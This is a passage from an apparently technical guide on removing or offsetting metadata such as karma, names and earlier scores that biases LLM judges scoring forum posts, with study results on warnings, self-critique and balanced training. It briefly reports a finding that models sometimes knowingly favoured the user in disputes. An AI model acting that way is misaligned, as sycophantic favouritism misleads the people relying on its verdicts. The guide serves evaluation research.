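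Lost text can be as damaging as leaked metadata. If an extractor drops the sentence about the office across the road, the judge will see a weaker argument than Lindqvist made, and may lower the score by more than a karma line would. Technical posts are especially vulnerable. In *AICC*, Trafilatura scored 0.55 on pages with tables, compared with 0.77 for MinerU-HTML, and 0.73 on pages with equations, compared with 0.89. LessWrong lets an agent omit some media, mathematics and tables from its Markdown, but a program that prepares technical posts for a judge shouldn't use that option.

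To test whether metadata gets through the cleaning program, the developer can save Lindqvist's page and make a copy with 3 karma, another author, another date and different comments. The program should produce exactly the same text from both, and any difference means that some metadata got through. The test takes very little compute because it doesn't involve the judge, so the developer can run it on hundreds of pages. It can't find clues in the body, since the body is the same in both copies.

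### Masking names in the text

A program can mask names by searching a text for every name on a list and replacing each match. Song and colleagues hid the sources of search results this way, replacing each site's names with "the website". Some names, such as Target, Nature and Apple, are also ordinary words, so the program matched them only in specified capitalised forms. It then searched the masked text again, and the researchers excluded any input in which a targeted name remained.

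For a forum post, the list should include the author's real name and username, the commenters' usernames, and the site's nicknames. It will still miss indirect references such as "as I argued in my book". A language model can recognise many of these, but it also makes mistakes.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured how often two older models made such mistakes. The models had to make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, without letting race or gender influence the decision. Each model could use a tool to send a rewritten prompt to a fresh copy of itself. The table shows how often the rewritten prompts still contained information they should have left out. The ranges cover two instructions.

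| Information left in the prompt | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit mention of race | 0% | 7–8% |
| Explicit mention of gender | 0% | 10–16% |
| Gendered pronouns | 18–33% | 65–78% |

The models removed direct statements more reliably than indirect clues. A model that cleans forum posts might similarly delete "142 karma" but leave "thanks for all the upvotes". Some prompts left out too much, even the question the copy had to answer.

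A model that rewrites a post to remove metadata may also improve its grammar or shorten its argument, and the judge would then score a different text. To prevent this, the developer can have the model return only a list of phrases to replace, then make the replacements with an ordinary program. Every other word stays the same, and a person can check the list quickly.

### Why the judge needs a new conversation

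Christian and Mazor also tested whether a model that has seen the information can judge as if it hadn't. They wrote 65 descriptions of decisions and varied the race and gender of the person in each. They compared each model's answers with those it gave when the description mentioned neither.

The researchers measured the gap between these answers in log-odds, a scale on which an increase of one unit multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. The table shows the average size of the gap, regardless of direction.

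| What the model saw | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The full description | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| The full description, then a version without race and gender in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The researchers added a redacted version to the same conversation and told the model to consider only that version. Its answers no longer systematically favoured any race or gender, but they moved further from the ones it gave without that information. A developer therefore shouldn't show the judge Lindqvist's full page and then paste in a clean copy.

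Giving the model a blinded copy's answer worked much better. For this test, the researchers redacted the copy's prompts themselves, so the models' redaction errors didn't affect the result. Both models usually adopted the copy's answer. The gap was smaller than with the full description alone, and no significant race or gender bias remained.

However, the models didn't always follow the copy. In a test with 60 disputes between the user and another person, the copy wasn't told which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's decision 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor interpret this difference as evidence that the models sometimes knowingly favoured the user.

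An LLM judge doesn't need to make this last decision, because the program can use the blinded copy's score as the result. The program should also request that score every time. When Christian and Mazor let the models choose whether to consult a blinded copy, and told them to ignore race and gender or to estimate their answer without that information, GPT-4.1 consulted one in only 24 to 35% of cases and Qwen in 8 to 30%.

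A new conversation also removes earlier scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that most of the judges they tested gave lower scores when they could see earlier ones. If Lindqvist submits a second draft, the judge should therefore receive it in a new conversation, with no mention of the first draft or its score.

### How much hiding the source changed

Song and colleagues tested removal on real search results. They replayed saved searches for 11 models under three conditions:

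| Condition | Site names in titles and text | Web address |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Masked | Removed |
| Address only | Masked | Shown |
| Original | Shown | Shown |

The average preference score of preferred sites was 5.8 percentage points higher in the original condition than in the hidden condition, and that of avoided sites was 5.9 points lower. In nine of the 11 models, restoring the address accounted for more than 80% of the total change.

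Some change would be likely even if sources had no influence, because the researchers had used the original results to classify the sites as preferred or avoided. Such labels usually fit the data they come from better than new data. But this can't explain most of the change, because the hidden and address-only conditions both used new runs.

Removing the source evidently weakens these preferences, but it may leave much of them in place. With everything visible, the median score was +15 points for the most common preferred sites and −18 for the most common avoided sites. Those medians cover a different group of sites from the averages in this experiment, so the comparison is rough. The preference that remains after a change of about 6 points could come from real differences between the results, such as better descriptions, or from clues that masking missed. A judge should respond to better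 descriptions, so the remaining preference isn't necessarily a bias.

Because the address has a strong effect, a program that uses a tool such as Anthropic's, which returns a page's address along with its text, should pass only the text to the model. Masking site names may still be useful, even though restoring them had little additional effect, because the models could already identify the site from its address. Names might matter more when the address is missing, which the experiment didn't test.

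Song and colleagues also used a blind judge to check which of the user's requirements each search result met. It agreed with human annotators on 85 to 89% of these checks, while two humans agreed with each other on 85 or 86%. A model can evidently do this well without knowing the source. But whether a listing mentions a swimming pool is much easier to judge than whether Lindqvist's argument is sound. Song and colleagues also didn't report how well the same judge did when it could see the source, so the result doesn't show that hiding the source made it more accurate.

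### Clues that remain in the text

Even after the program has removed the obvious metadata and extracted the body perfectly, the text can still reveal to the judge who wrote it or how readers received it, which is called leakage.

| Source of leakage | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The model read a famous post and its comments during training | Ask the model for the post's author, site and karma |
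| Remarks about votes | "Thanks for all the upvotes" | Search for words such as "upvote", "karma" and "edit", then read the matches |
| Replies | The author quotes praise from a comment | Search for commenters' names and phrases from their comments |
| Links | An address contains the author's username | List every address in the cleaned text |
| Style and subject | Only one member writes about sick leave | Ask the model to pick the author from a short list, and compare its accuracy with chance |
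| Search tools | The judge finds the original page | Read the log of its searches and the pages it opened |

The developer should ask about the author or karma in a separate conversation from the scoring. Otherwise, the questions themselves may cause reputation to influence the scores.

If a model correctly guesses that Lindqvist's post is popular, it may have inferred this from the post's clear writing and good arguments, which is a judgement of the text rather than leakage. If it gives the exact figure of 142, it has probably remembered the page. The developer can avoid most of this problem by using posts published after the model's training data ends. For older posts, the developer can check whether the scores agree more closely with karma for the ones the model recognises.

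Research on anonymous papers suggests that style and subject are harder to remove. Earlier work cited in *ECHO* (2026) found clues to authors' identities in their citations, writing style and choice of topics. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested whether models could identify authors from titles and abstracts alone. The test used papers published after the models' training and gave the models five possible authors for each paper. When all five worked in the same field, Qwen2.5-72B ranked the right author first 42% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

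Twenty researchers who tried the same task were right only 11% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The model's advantage over chance is therefore more informative than its advantage over the researchers.

The model's success also depended on the other candidates. Gloire and Mitra had the model form the smallest group of candidates that together received at least half of its confidence. The table compares how often this group contained the author with how often a random group of the same size would.

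| Wrong candidates | Average size of the group | Author in the group | Author in a random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors from unrelated fields | 1.82 | 84% | 36% |
| Experts found through Semantic Scholar | 1.95 | 62% | 39% |
| More closely matched experts found through OpenAlex | 2.78 | 51% | 56% |

By this measure, the model did no better than chance against the most closely matched candidates, so it may have recognised authors more by their subject than by how they present ideas. On the Quayside Forum, the subject could be enough to identify Lindqvist if no other member writes about sick leave.

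The experiment measured whether a model can identify an author when asked to. A judge that only has to score the text may never infer who wrote it. The models tested were also older, and newer ones may be better at recognising authors.

Search tools are a more serious problem, because the judge could search for a sentence from Lindqvist's post and open the page that shows the karma. Language models can already do much harder searches. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026), an agent with full internet access identified users of Hacker News, a technology forum, with high precision from their pseudonymous profiles and conversations.

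The simplest solution is to give the judge no search tool. If the judge needs one to check facts, the developer can block the forum and any copies of it, such as GreaterWrong for a LessWrong post. A separate program could also do the research and give the judge only the relevant facts, without the pages they came from.

### An audit with low and high votes

Before spending much effort on removing metadata, a developer may want to audit how strongly the judge responds to votes. The audit uses three versions of each text: one without a vote count, one with a low count and one with a high count. For the Quayside Forum, these might have no karma line, "3 karma" and "142 karma". The judge scores each version in a new conversation.

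The difference between the scores for the high and low versions measures the effect of the number. Comparing the average of those two scores with the blind score measures the effect of including the extra line at all.

The number of texts needed is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences and δ is the smallest shift the developer wants to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size. If σ is 0.8 points and δ is 0.2, the audit needs about 126 texts. Detecting a shift of 0.1 points would take four times as many, about 502.

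With 126 texts, the 95% interval extends about 0.14 points on either side of the measured shift. If that shift is 0.05, the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.19. The developer can then say that a shift above 0.2 is unlikely, but not that votes have no effect.

A developer with fewer texts can repeat each request. If repeated scores for the same version have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, random variation adds 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 to the variance of each paired difference. The total variance is 0.8² = 0.64, so the remaining 0.14 comes from real differences in how texts respond to votes. Scoring each version four times and averaging the scores reduces the random part to 0.125 and the total to 0.265. The audit then needs only 52 texts.

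Scoring each text repeatedly requires fewer texts but not fewer requests. Comparing two versions of 126 texts takes 252 requests, while scoring two versions of 52 texts four times each takes 416. If texts are plentiful, testing more of them once uses fewer requests. Repeated scores still help find individual posts whose scores change strongly with votes, even when the average shift is close to zero.

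The audit should use real posts of the kind the judge will score and run in the same program as the judge, since Popov's results changed with how the text reached the model. It should be repeated when the developer changes the model. Careful removal matters more if the audit finds a large shift in scores. If the shift is small, an occasional missed vote count will probably do little harm.

### Information that removal discards

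Some metadata can help the judge. A post from 2024 may describe the best AI systems accurately for its time but look badly wrong in late 2026. If the question is whether the author reasoned well from the evidence then available, the judge needs the date. The developer can add the date to the fields to keep, then run a paired test with different dates to check for an unwanted preference for newer texts.

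The judge may also need information from the comments. If Tomas R. had pointed out that the office across the road did have posters, a judge asked whether Lindqvist's conclusion is true would need to know that. The program can supply his comment without his name or the votes. If it supplies several comments, it should shuffle them, because the forum's usual order would reveal which ones voters preferred.

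Names also show who is speaking to whom. In the discussion of TurnTrout's post, one commenter called the username perhaps the most important sign of a comment's quality, and said they also read a reply differently if it comes from the post's author. Replacing names with labels such as "Person A" and "Person B" hides who the writers are but still shows which replies come from the post's author, as long as each person has the same label throughout. Christian and Mazor used similar labels to hide which side of a dispute was the user's.

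### Adding the votes afterwards

Votes may still improve an estimate of a post's quality, particularly when the judge reads poorly and the voters know the subject. A two-step method can use them without showing them to the judge. The judge first scores the text blind, and the program then combines the score with the votes using a fixed rule, such as

final score = blind score + 0.2 × z.

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the post's karma exceeds the average for posts from the same month. If Lindqvist's post has a blind score of 6.5 and its karma is 1.5 standard deviations above average, its final score is 6.8. The weight of 0.2 is only an example, since the right value depends on how accurate the judge and voters are and how often they make the same mistakes.

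A fixed rule lets the developer control how much votes count, which a combined prompt doesn't. The program can ignore karma until a post has received at least ten votes, or use the share of positive votes instead of the total so that popular subjects have less of an advantage. An editor who only wants to know how well Lindqvist argues can set the weight on votes to zero without running the judge again. The program should combine the judge's score and the votes with ordinary arithmetic, because a model asked to combine them might give votes more weight on some posts than on others.

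Keeping the blind score also makes it possible to see where the judge and the voters disagree. If a post scores 4 but has some of the highest karma on the forum, a person can read it to find out whether the judge missed something or the voters rewarded a popular opinion. A commenter on TurnTrout's post suggested a similar rule for people, under which users could vote only if they hadn't seen the existing score.

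To choose the weight, the developer needs a separate measure of quality, such as ratings from experts who read the posts without seeing the votes. Karma can't be this measure, because it would then get all the weight. Around a hundred rated posts might be enough for a rough estimate. The developer can then use another set of rated posts to check whether the combined score predicts the experts' ratings better than the blind score.

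## Keeping the metadata but trying to cancel its effect

A developer can't always remove the metadata, because the judge may run inside a product whose prompt the developer can't edit, or may be an agent that has to open the live page. The developer can still tell the judge to ignore the karma, have it reason for longer or check its own verdict, or train it to rely less on such cues.

When testing these remedies, the blind score has to come from a prompt with the same instruction, because an instruction can change the score of a text that has no metadata. Suppose Lindqvist's post averages 6.5 blind and 7.1 with 142 karma. The developer adds a warning about karma, and the post with 142 karma now averages 6.6, close to the original blind score. If the warning also lowers the blind score to 6.0, the karma still adds 0.6 points, as much as before.

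### Telling the judge to ignore it

Kapetanovic and colleagues made this comparison with GPT-4.1 and one summary. In one prompt, they warned the model to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata, ending with "Metadata MUST NOT influence your judgment". In another, they told it to analyse the text one criterion at a time before scoring it. The last column of the table shows how much the new score rose for each extra point in the earlier score.

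| Prompt | Score without metadata | Score with metadata | Shift | Rise per point of earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |

The warning raised the score with metadata by 0.23 points and the score without metadata by slightly more, so the shift was as large as before.

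The warning did make the size of the earlier score matter very little. Under the ordinary prompt, an earlier score of 3.9 led to a new score about 0.8 points higher than an earlier score of 1.0 did, but with the warning the new scores were almost the same. If every text in a batch has an earlier score, the warning could therefore make their ranking fairer, although they would all still score lower than they would blind.

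The same warning worked better on the marketing messages. Invented wrong labels had lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on 219 of them by 7.8 percentage points, but with the warning the average change was zero (interval −5.0 to +4.6). Seven of the 163 correct verdicts still switched to the invented label, and since the number of correct verdicts stayed at 163, at least seven wrong verdicts must have become correct.

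The warning was less effective on the 222 messages that the older model had misclassified. With the warning, GPT-4.1 corrected 66 of them when it didn't see the wrong label and 50 when it did. Under the ordinary prompt, it corrected 48 and 25. The label still prevented about a quarter of the corrections with the warning, compared with about half without it.

A warning may weaken the influence of what the metadata reports, such as a particular label or number, but not the influence of having metadata in the prompt at all. This would fit the results of both tasks, but one summary and one set of messages are too little evidence to establish it.

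Vaguer instructions have worked less well. Khan and colleagues asked models choosing news articles not to favour any source, which sometimes increased the models' preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that telling models to be "neutral and unbiased" usually did not reduce their preference for candidates and technologies aligned with themselves.

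Debiasing prompts can also reduce accuracy. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, tried them on two small Qwen models that answered questions after reading that a majority preferred the wrong answer. The prompts raised the smaller model's accuracy from 68.3% to 75.4% but lowered the larger one's from 70.1% to 64.9%.

Telling a model to ignore a cue can fail completely if the model has learned to depend on it. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) trained small open models on multiple-choice questions in which the tag "(Reward: 5)" always stood beside the right answer. They then moved the tag to a wrong answer and told two of the models to ignore it. Qwen3-8B still chose the tagged answer 97% of the time, and Gemma-2-9B always did. On questions without tags, the trained models were right 72 to 78% of the time on average, so a developer who ran only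 that test would not have noticed the problem.

### Counter-claims and missing facts

Contradicting a judge's assumptions about a source might have more effect than telling the judge to ignore the source. Song and colleagues tested this on the shopping agents from their experiment on missing prices. Each agent chose between a product from a site it preferred and one from a site it avoided. The general disclaimer was that the source's address "has no relation whatsoever to the product's price". The counter-claim was that the avoided retailer usually sells cheap products.

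The table shows how often the agent chose the product from the preferred site.

| Agent | No remedy | Disclaimer | Counter-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 97.7% | 73.9% |

The disclaimer changed the rate by at most about one point, while the counter-claim lowered it by 7 to 23 points. With the counter-claim, GPT-5.4-nano chose each product nearly half the time, as an agent with no preference would.

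But an agent whose choices split evenly may still be judging products by their source, because the counter-claim gives it a second assumption about a retailer that offsets the first. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this counteracts the preference without removing its cause. The developer also has to know which retailer the agent avoids, and the claim may be false. If the avoided retailer is expensive, an agent that believes the claim will sometimes choose a product that costs too much.

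A counter-claim that exactly cancels the average bias would still leave errors in individual verdicts. Suppose high karma adds 0.8 points to the scores of half the popular posts on the Quayside Forum and nothing to the rest. The developer tells the judge that the forum's popular posts are usually overrated, which takes 0.4 points off each one. The average shift is now zero, but half the popular posts still score 0.4 points too high, and the other half, which had correct scores before, score 0.4 too low.

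Supplying the missing fact avoids this problem. Song and colleagues added a price to both listings, which weakened the preference more than the counter-claim did for Tulu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but less for the other three agents. Unlike a counter-claim, a true price is useful whichever shop the agent prefers. The main difficulty is that often nobody has the missing fact.

A program could tell the judge how many people work across the road from Lindqvist if the question is whether the posters worked. But if the judge is rating how well Lindqvist argues, supplying that number would give the post credit for information it left out.

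Telling a model what to look for can also work. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano choose between sellers on Amazon. It picked the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. An editor could tell a judge to check whether Lindqvist considers other reasons for the fall in sick days. But clear criteria alone won't cancel the effect of metadata, since all the scoring prompts that Kapetanovic and colleagues used already contained a scoring guide.

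### Does more reasoning help?

In the test with one summary, step-by-step analysis increased the shift from −0.43 to −0.63. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) concluded instead that models are more robust when they reason before giving a verdict. They ran Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode off and on, and measured how often it kept its verdict after they added a sentence about one of the two answers.

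| Added sentence | Verdict unchanged, thinking off | Verdict unchanged, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of people prefer this assistant | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| The assistant is a named model or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| An irrelevant fact, such as volunteering at an animal shelter | 89.2% | 93.8% |

Thinking raised consistency by 5.2 points for the popularity claim and by 4.6 points for the irrelevant sentence. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from steadier verdicts in general rather than from resistance to popularity. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because a judge's verdicts can vary less at random and still respond to a cue as strongly as before.

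In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, the shift grew with step-by-step analysis because the blind score rose. The score with metadata hardly changed, from 3.82 to 3.83. The stronger evidence against step-by-step analysis is that the influence of the earlier score's size nearly doubled, as the last column of their results shows. GPT-4.1 was also following a one-line instruction to analyse the text, whereas Qwen3's developers had trained it to reason.

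*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compares two reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The table shows the average accuracy each judge lost when a false cue supported the wrong answer. The figures for majority claims come from four sets of answers ranked by human preference, and those for authority claims from four sets of factual questions.

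| Judge | Type | Points lost to false majorities | Points lost to false authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 20.5 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 36.5 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B, made from Llama-3.3-70B | Reasoning | 27.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 7.3 | 6.5 |

The choice of model evidently matters more than whether it reasons before answering. Both reasoning models lost less accuracy to false majorities than their non-reasoning counterparts did, but R1-70B lost more to false authorities than its counterpart did. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, was the least affected by both cues.

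Studies also disagree about whether reasoning reduces anchoring. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that a reasoning model was less susceptible to an opening price in simulated negotiations. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models short business decisions, some with an irrelevant number, and varied how long the reasoning models could think. Answers shifted towards the number in every model, by 16% of the answer scale on average. More thinking did not reliably weaken anchoring or any of the five other biases in the study.

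The settings may explain some of the difference. An opening price comes from someone with an interest in the outcome, so a model that thinks about it may recognise a bargaining tactic, while a number in a business report offers no such clue. Kraishan's study also covers a limited amount of thinking, because the models didn't always use all the tokens they were allowed. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192.

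Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five questions that tested for it, but only by about a tenth, and chance could explain the result (p = 0.057).

Reasoning should help most when it lets the judge check the answer, since votes and reputation add less information when the judge reads the text more accurately. But the judge also has to trust its own result enough to keep it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues describe a model that correctly worked out that clocks on a fast spaceship appear to run slow, then switched after noticing that an "authoritative analysis" recommended the other answer. More reasoning would not have prevented this mistake, because the model had already solved the problem.

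### Having the judge check its own verdict

A developer can instead ask the judge to look for bias in a verdict it has already given. In October 2026, Yin, Wu and colleagues compared three remedies in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. The first was a warning that named the bias and described how it works. In the second, self-critique, the judge checked its verdict for that bias and then decided again. The third used RBD-8B, a small model trained to detect bias, as the critic.

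The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer on 500 questions with claims about a majority and 500 in which the wrong answer cited invented authorities.

| Judge | Cue | No remedy | Warning | Self-critique | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Majority | 95.4% | 96.8% | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Majority | 88.4% | 89.0% | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Majority | 90.2% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 92.6% |
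| Claude Opus 4.6 | Authority | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Authority | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Authority | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |

Every remedy helped every judge with both cues. Self-critique worked best against majorities, and the warning worked best against authorities. The ordinary prompt for the authority test already included an instruction to avoid any potential bias, so naming the specific cue seems to matter.

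These results don't show how much of the bias each remedy removed, because Yin and colleagues don't report accuracy on the same questions without the cue. A judge could also score 100% on the authority test by rejecting every answer with a citation, because only the wrong answers had one. The researchers had also rewritten the right answers to sound casual. On a forum, where a cited study usually exists, rejecting answers with citations would penalise careful authors. The citations were also part of the answers, so the test is closer to an author claiming expertise in a post than to a name in the page header.

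Self-critique was particularly weak against false authorities. Without a remedy, Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 of the authority questions wrong. Self-critique corrected 28 of these, while the warning corrected 62. In one case, the question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed, and the judge chose the answer that the paper documented a link with vaccination. When it reviewed this verdict, it noted that the research was fraudulent, but concluded that it had chosen the answer for its relevance and so wasn't biased.

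A critic looking for karma bias could make the same mistake. It might recognise that 142 karma is weak evidence about Lindqvist's reasoning, then attribute the high score to the clear writing. Self-critique depends on the judge's explanation of its own verdict, which is unreliable evidence.

The critic also did better when it was told which bias to look for. When Yin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 look for "any systematic bias" instead, its accuracy stayed at 95.4% with majority claims and rose only to 80.8% with false authorities. They describe the general version as nearly as effective as the specific one, which is fair for some of the seven biases they tested but not for these two.

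RBD-8B was trained on majority claims but not on authority claims, so its gains on authority claims are encouraging. But it made judges worse in five of nine tests on biases it had not been trained on. It also made Gemma less consistent when the two answers swapped places, with the share of unchanged verdicts falling from 83.7% to 60.4%. Yin and colleagues expect a version trained on the new biases to do better.

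*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026) compared nine remedies, but tested them only for biases involving position, length, style and the judge's own model family, so it has no figures for popularity or authority. The most successful remedy combined a scoring guide with step-by-step analysis and ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers. It raised agreement with human judges by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

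A judge can agree better with people without becoming less sensitive to votes. Swapping the order of two answers balances out the effect of position, but each answer keeps its vote count when it moves. To balance out the effect of votes, the program would have to swap the vote counts too, and a program that can swap them can also delete them.

### Training on examples where the cue doesn't help

Developers who can change the model have more options, such as subtracting the internal direction that Xu and colleagues found. Most of the research is about training on examples where the cue doesn't help predict the right verdict, which should weaken the model's reliance on it.

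After the balanced training by Song and colleagues, their three small models chose Amazon in 50 to 52% of equal pairs, down from 54 to 63%. The study didn't test whether the models also lost preferences for sources absent from the training.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues applied the same idea to majority claims using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that receive a high reward. The claimed majority was right in half of the training questions. The model received a reward for a right answer, plus a bonus if the majority was wrong, and a penalty for following a wrong majority. It received no bonus for agreeing with a right majority, because that could have taught it to follow majorities.

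The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on 432 questions from subjects left out of the training. If a cue had no effect, accuracy would be the same whether the cue was right or wrong, so the last column measures the cue's influence.

| Cue | Training | No cue | Cue is right | Cue is wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Before | 77.0% | 83.8% | 70.1% | 13.7 points |
| Majority | After | 84.4% | 91.9% | 83.3% | 8.6 points |
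| Authority | Before | 77.0% | 82.5% | 73.1% | 9.4 points |
| Authority | After | 84.4% | 87.9% | 75.6% | 12.3 points |

Training improved accuracy in every column, but much of the gain came from the model answering better in general. The influence of majorities fell by about a third. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also report that resistance carried over to authority claims, which the model had not seen in training. After a false authority claim, the model kept 72.9% of its verdicts, up from 68.5%. But by the measure in the last column, the influence of authorities didn't fall and may have risen, though a change of 3 points could be due to chance.

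The training data had to balance right and wrong majorities. When trained only on wrong majorities, the model kept more of its verdicts against a wrong majority (84.2%, up from 63.6%) but fewer when the majority was right (71.2%, down from 90.4%). It had learned to distrust majorities, the same kind of second bias that a counter-claim creates.

Jia and Wu show that leaving a reliable cue in the training data can make a model depend on it. They trained Qwen3-8B on science questions with a tag that marked the right answer either always or half the time, then moved the tag to a wrong answer. The model trained with the always-correct tag followed it 94.6% of the time, compared with 5.3% for the model trained with the less reliable tag. On mathematics questions, the always-correct tag also stopped models from learning the task properly. Without the tag, they got 32 to 41% of answers right, compared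 with 81 to 87% for models trained with the less reliable tag.

Even a small amount of such data may be harmful, since Jia and Wu found signs of dependence when only 1% of the training examples had tags. A developer who trains a judge on forum posts should remove the votes from every post, or shuffle them so that they no longer predict which post is better. Removing the votes prevents the judge from learning a new shortcut, while shuffling them may also weaken a shortcut it already has, as balanced training did for Amazon.

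Balanced training teaches the judge that votes contain no information, which is false on most forums. This is a drawback if the judge will later need to use real votes, so the method is best suited to a judge that should always assess the text alone.

### Costs and failures

A developer who has to leave karma visible to the judge could start by adding a warning that names karma specifically, which takes little effort, and then repeat the audit of how the judge responds to votes. The table compares the warning with the other remedies.

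| Remedy | Evidence | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about earlier scores or labels | Kapetanovic and colleagues: no smaller shift on a summary, no average loss of accuracy on messages with an invented label | 6% more tokens | Scores still fell when metadata was present |
| Warning that names and explains the bias | Yin and colleagues: 1 to 6 points more accurate with majority claims, 12 to 24 with false authorities | A few lines in the prompt | May make the judge distrust cues that are right |
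| Counter-claim | Song and colleagues: preference for a site fell by 7 to 23 points | One sentence for each source | Adds a second bias, and the claim may be false |
| Supplying the missing fact | Song and colleagues: preference fell by 3 to 28 points | Finding the fact | The fact may not be available |
| More reasoning | Jayarao and colleagues: steadier verdicts. Kraishan: no reliable fall in anchoring | About 1.5 to 2.5 times the computation for Qwen3-4B | The judge may solve the problem, then defer to the cue |
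| Self-critique | Yin and colleagues: 2 to 6 points more accurate with majority claims, 6 to 15 with false authorities | Two more requests for each verdict | The critic may find an innocent reason for a biased verdict |
| Trained detector | Yin and colleagues: 1 to 3 points more accurate with majority claims, 2 to 11 with false authorities | A second model and examples to train it | Can make judges worse on biases it wasn't trained to detect |
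| Balanced training | Song and colleagues: preference for Amazon nearly gone. Wang, Zhao and colleagues: influence of majorities down by a third | Thousands of examples and the ability to retrain the model | May not carry over to other cues |
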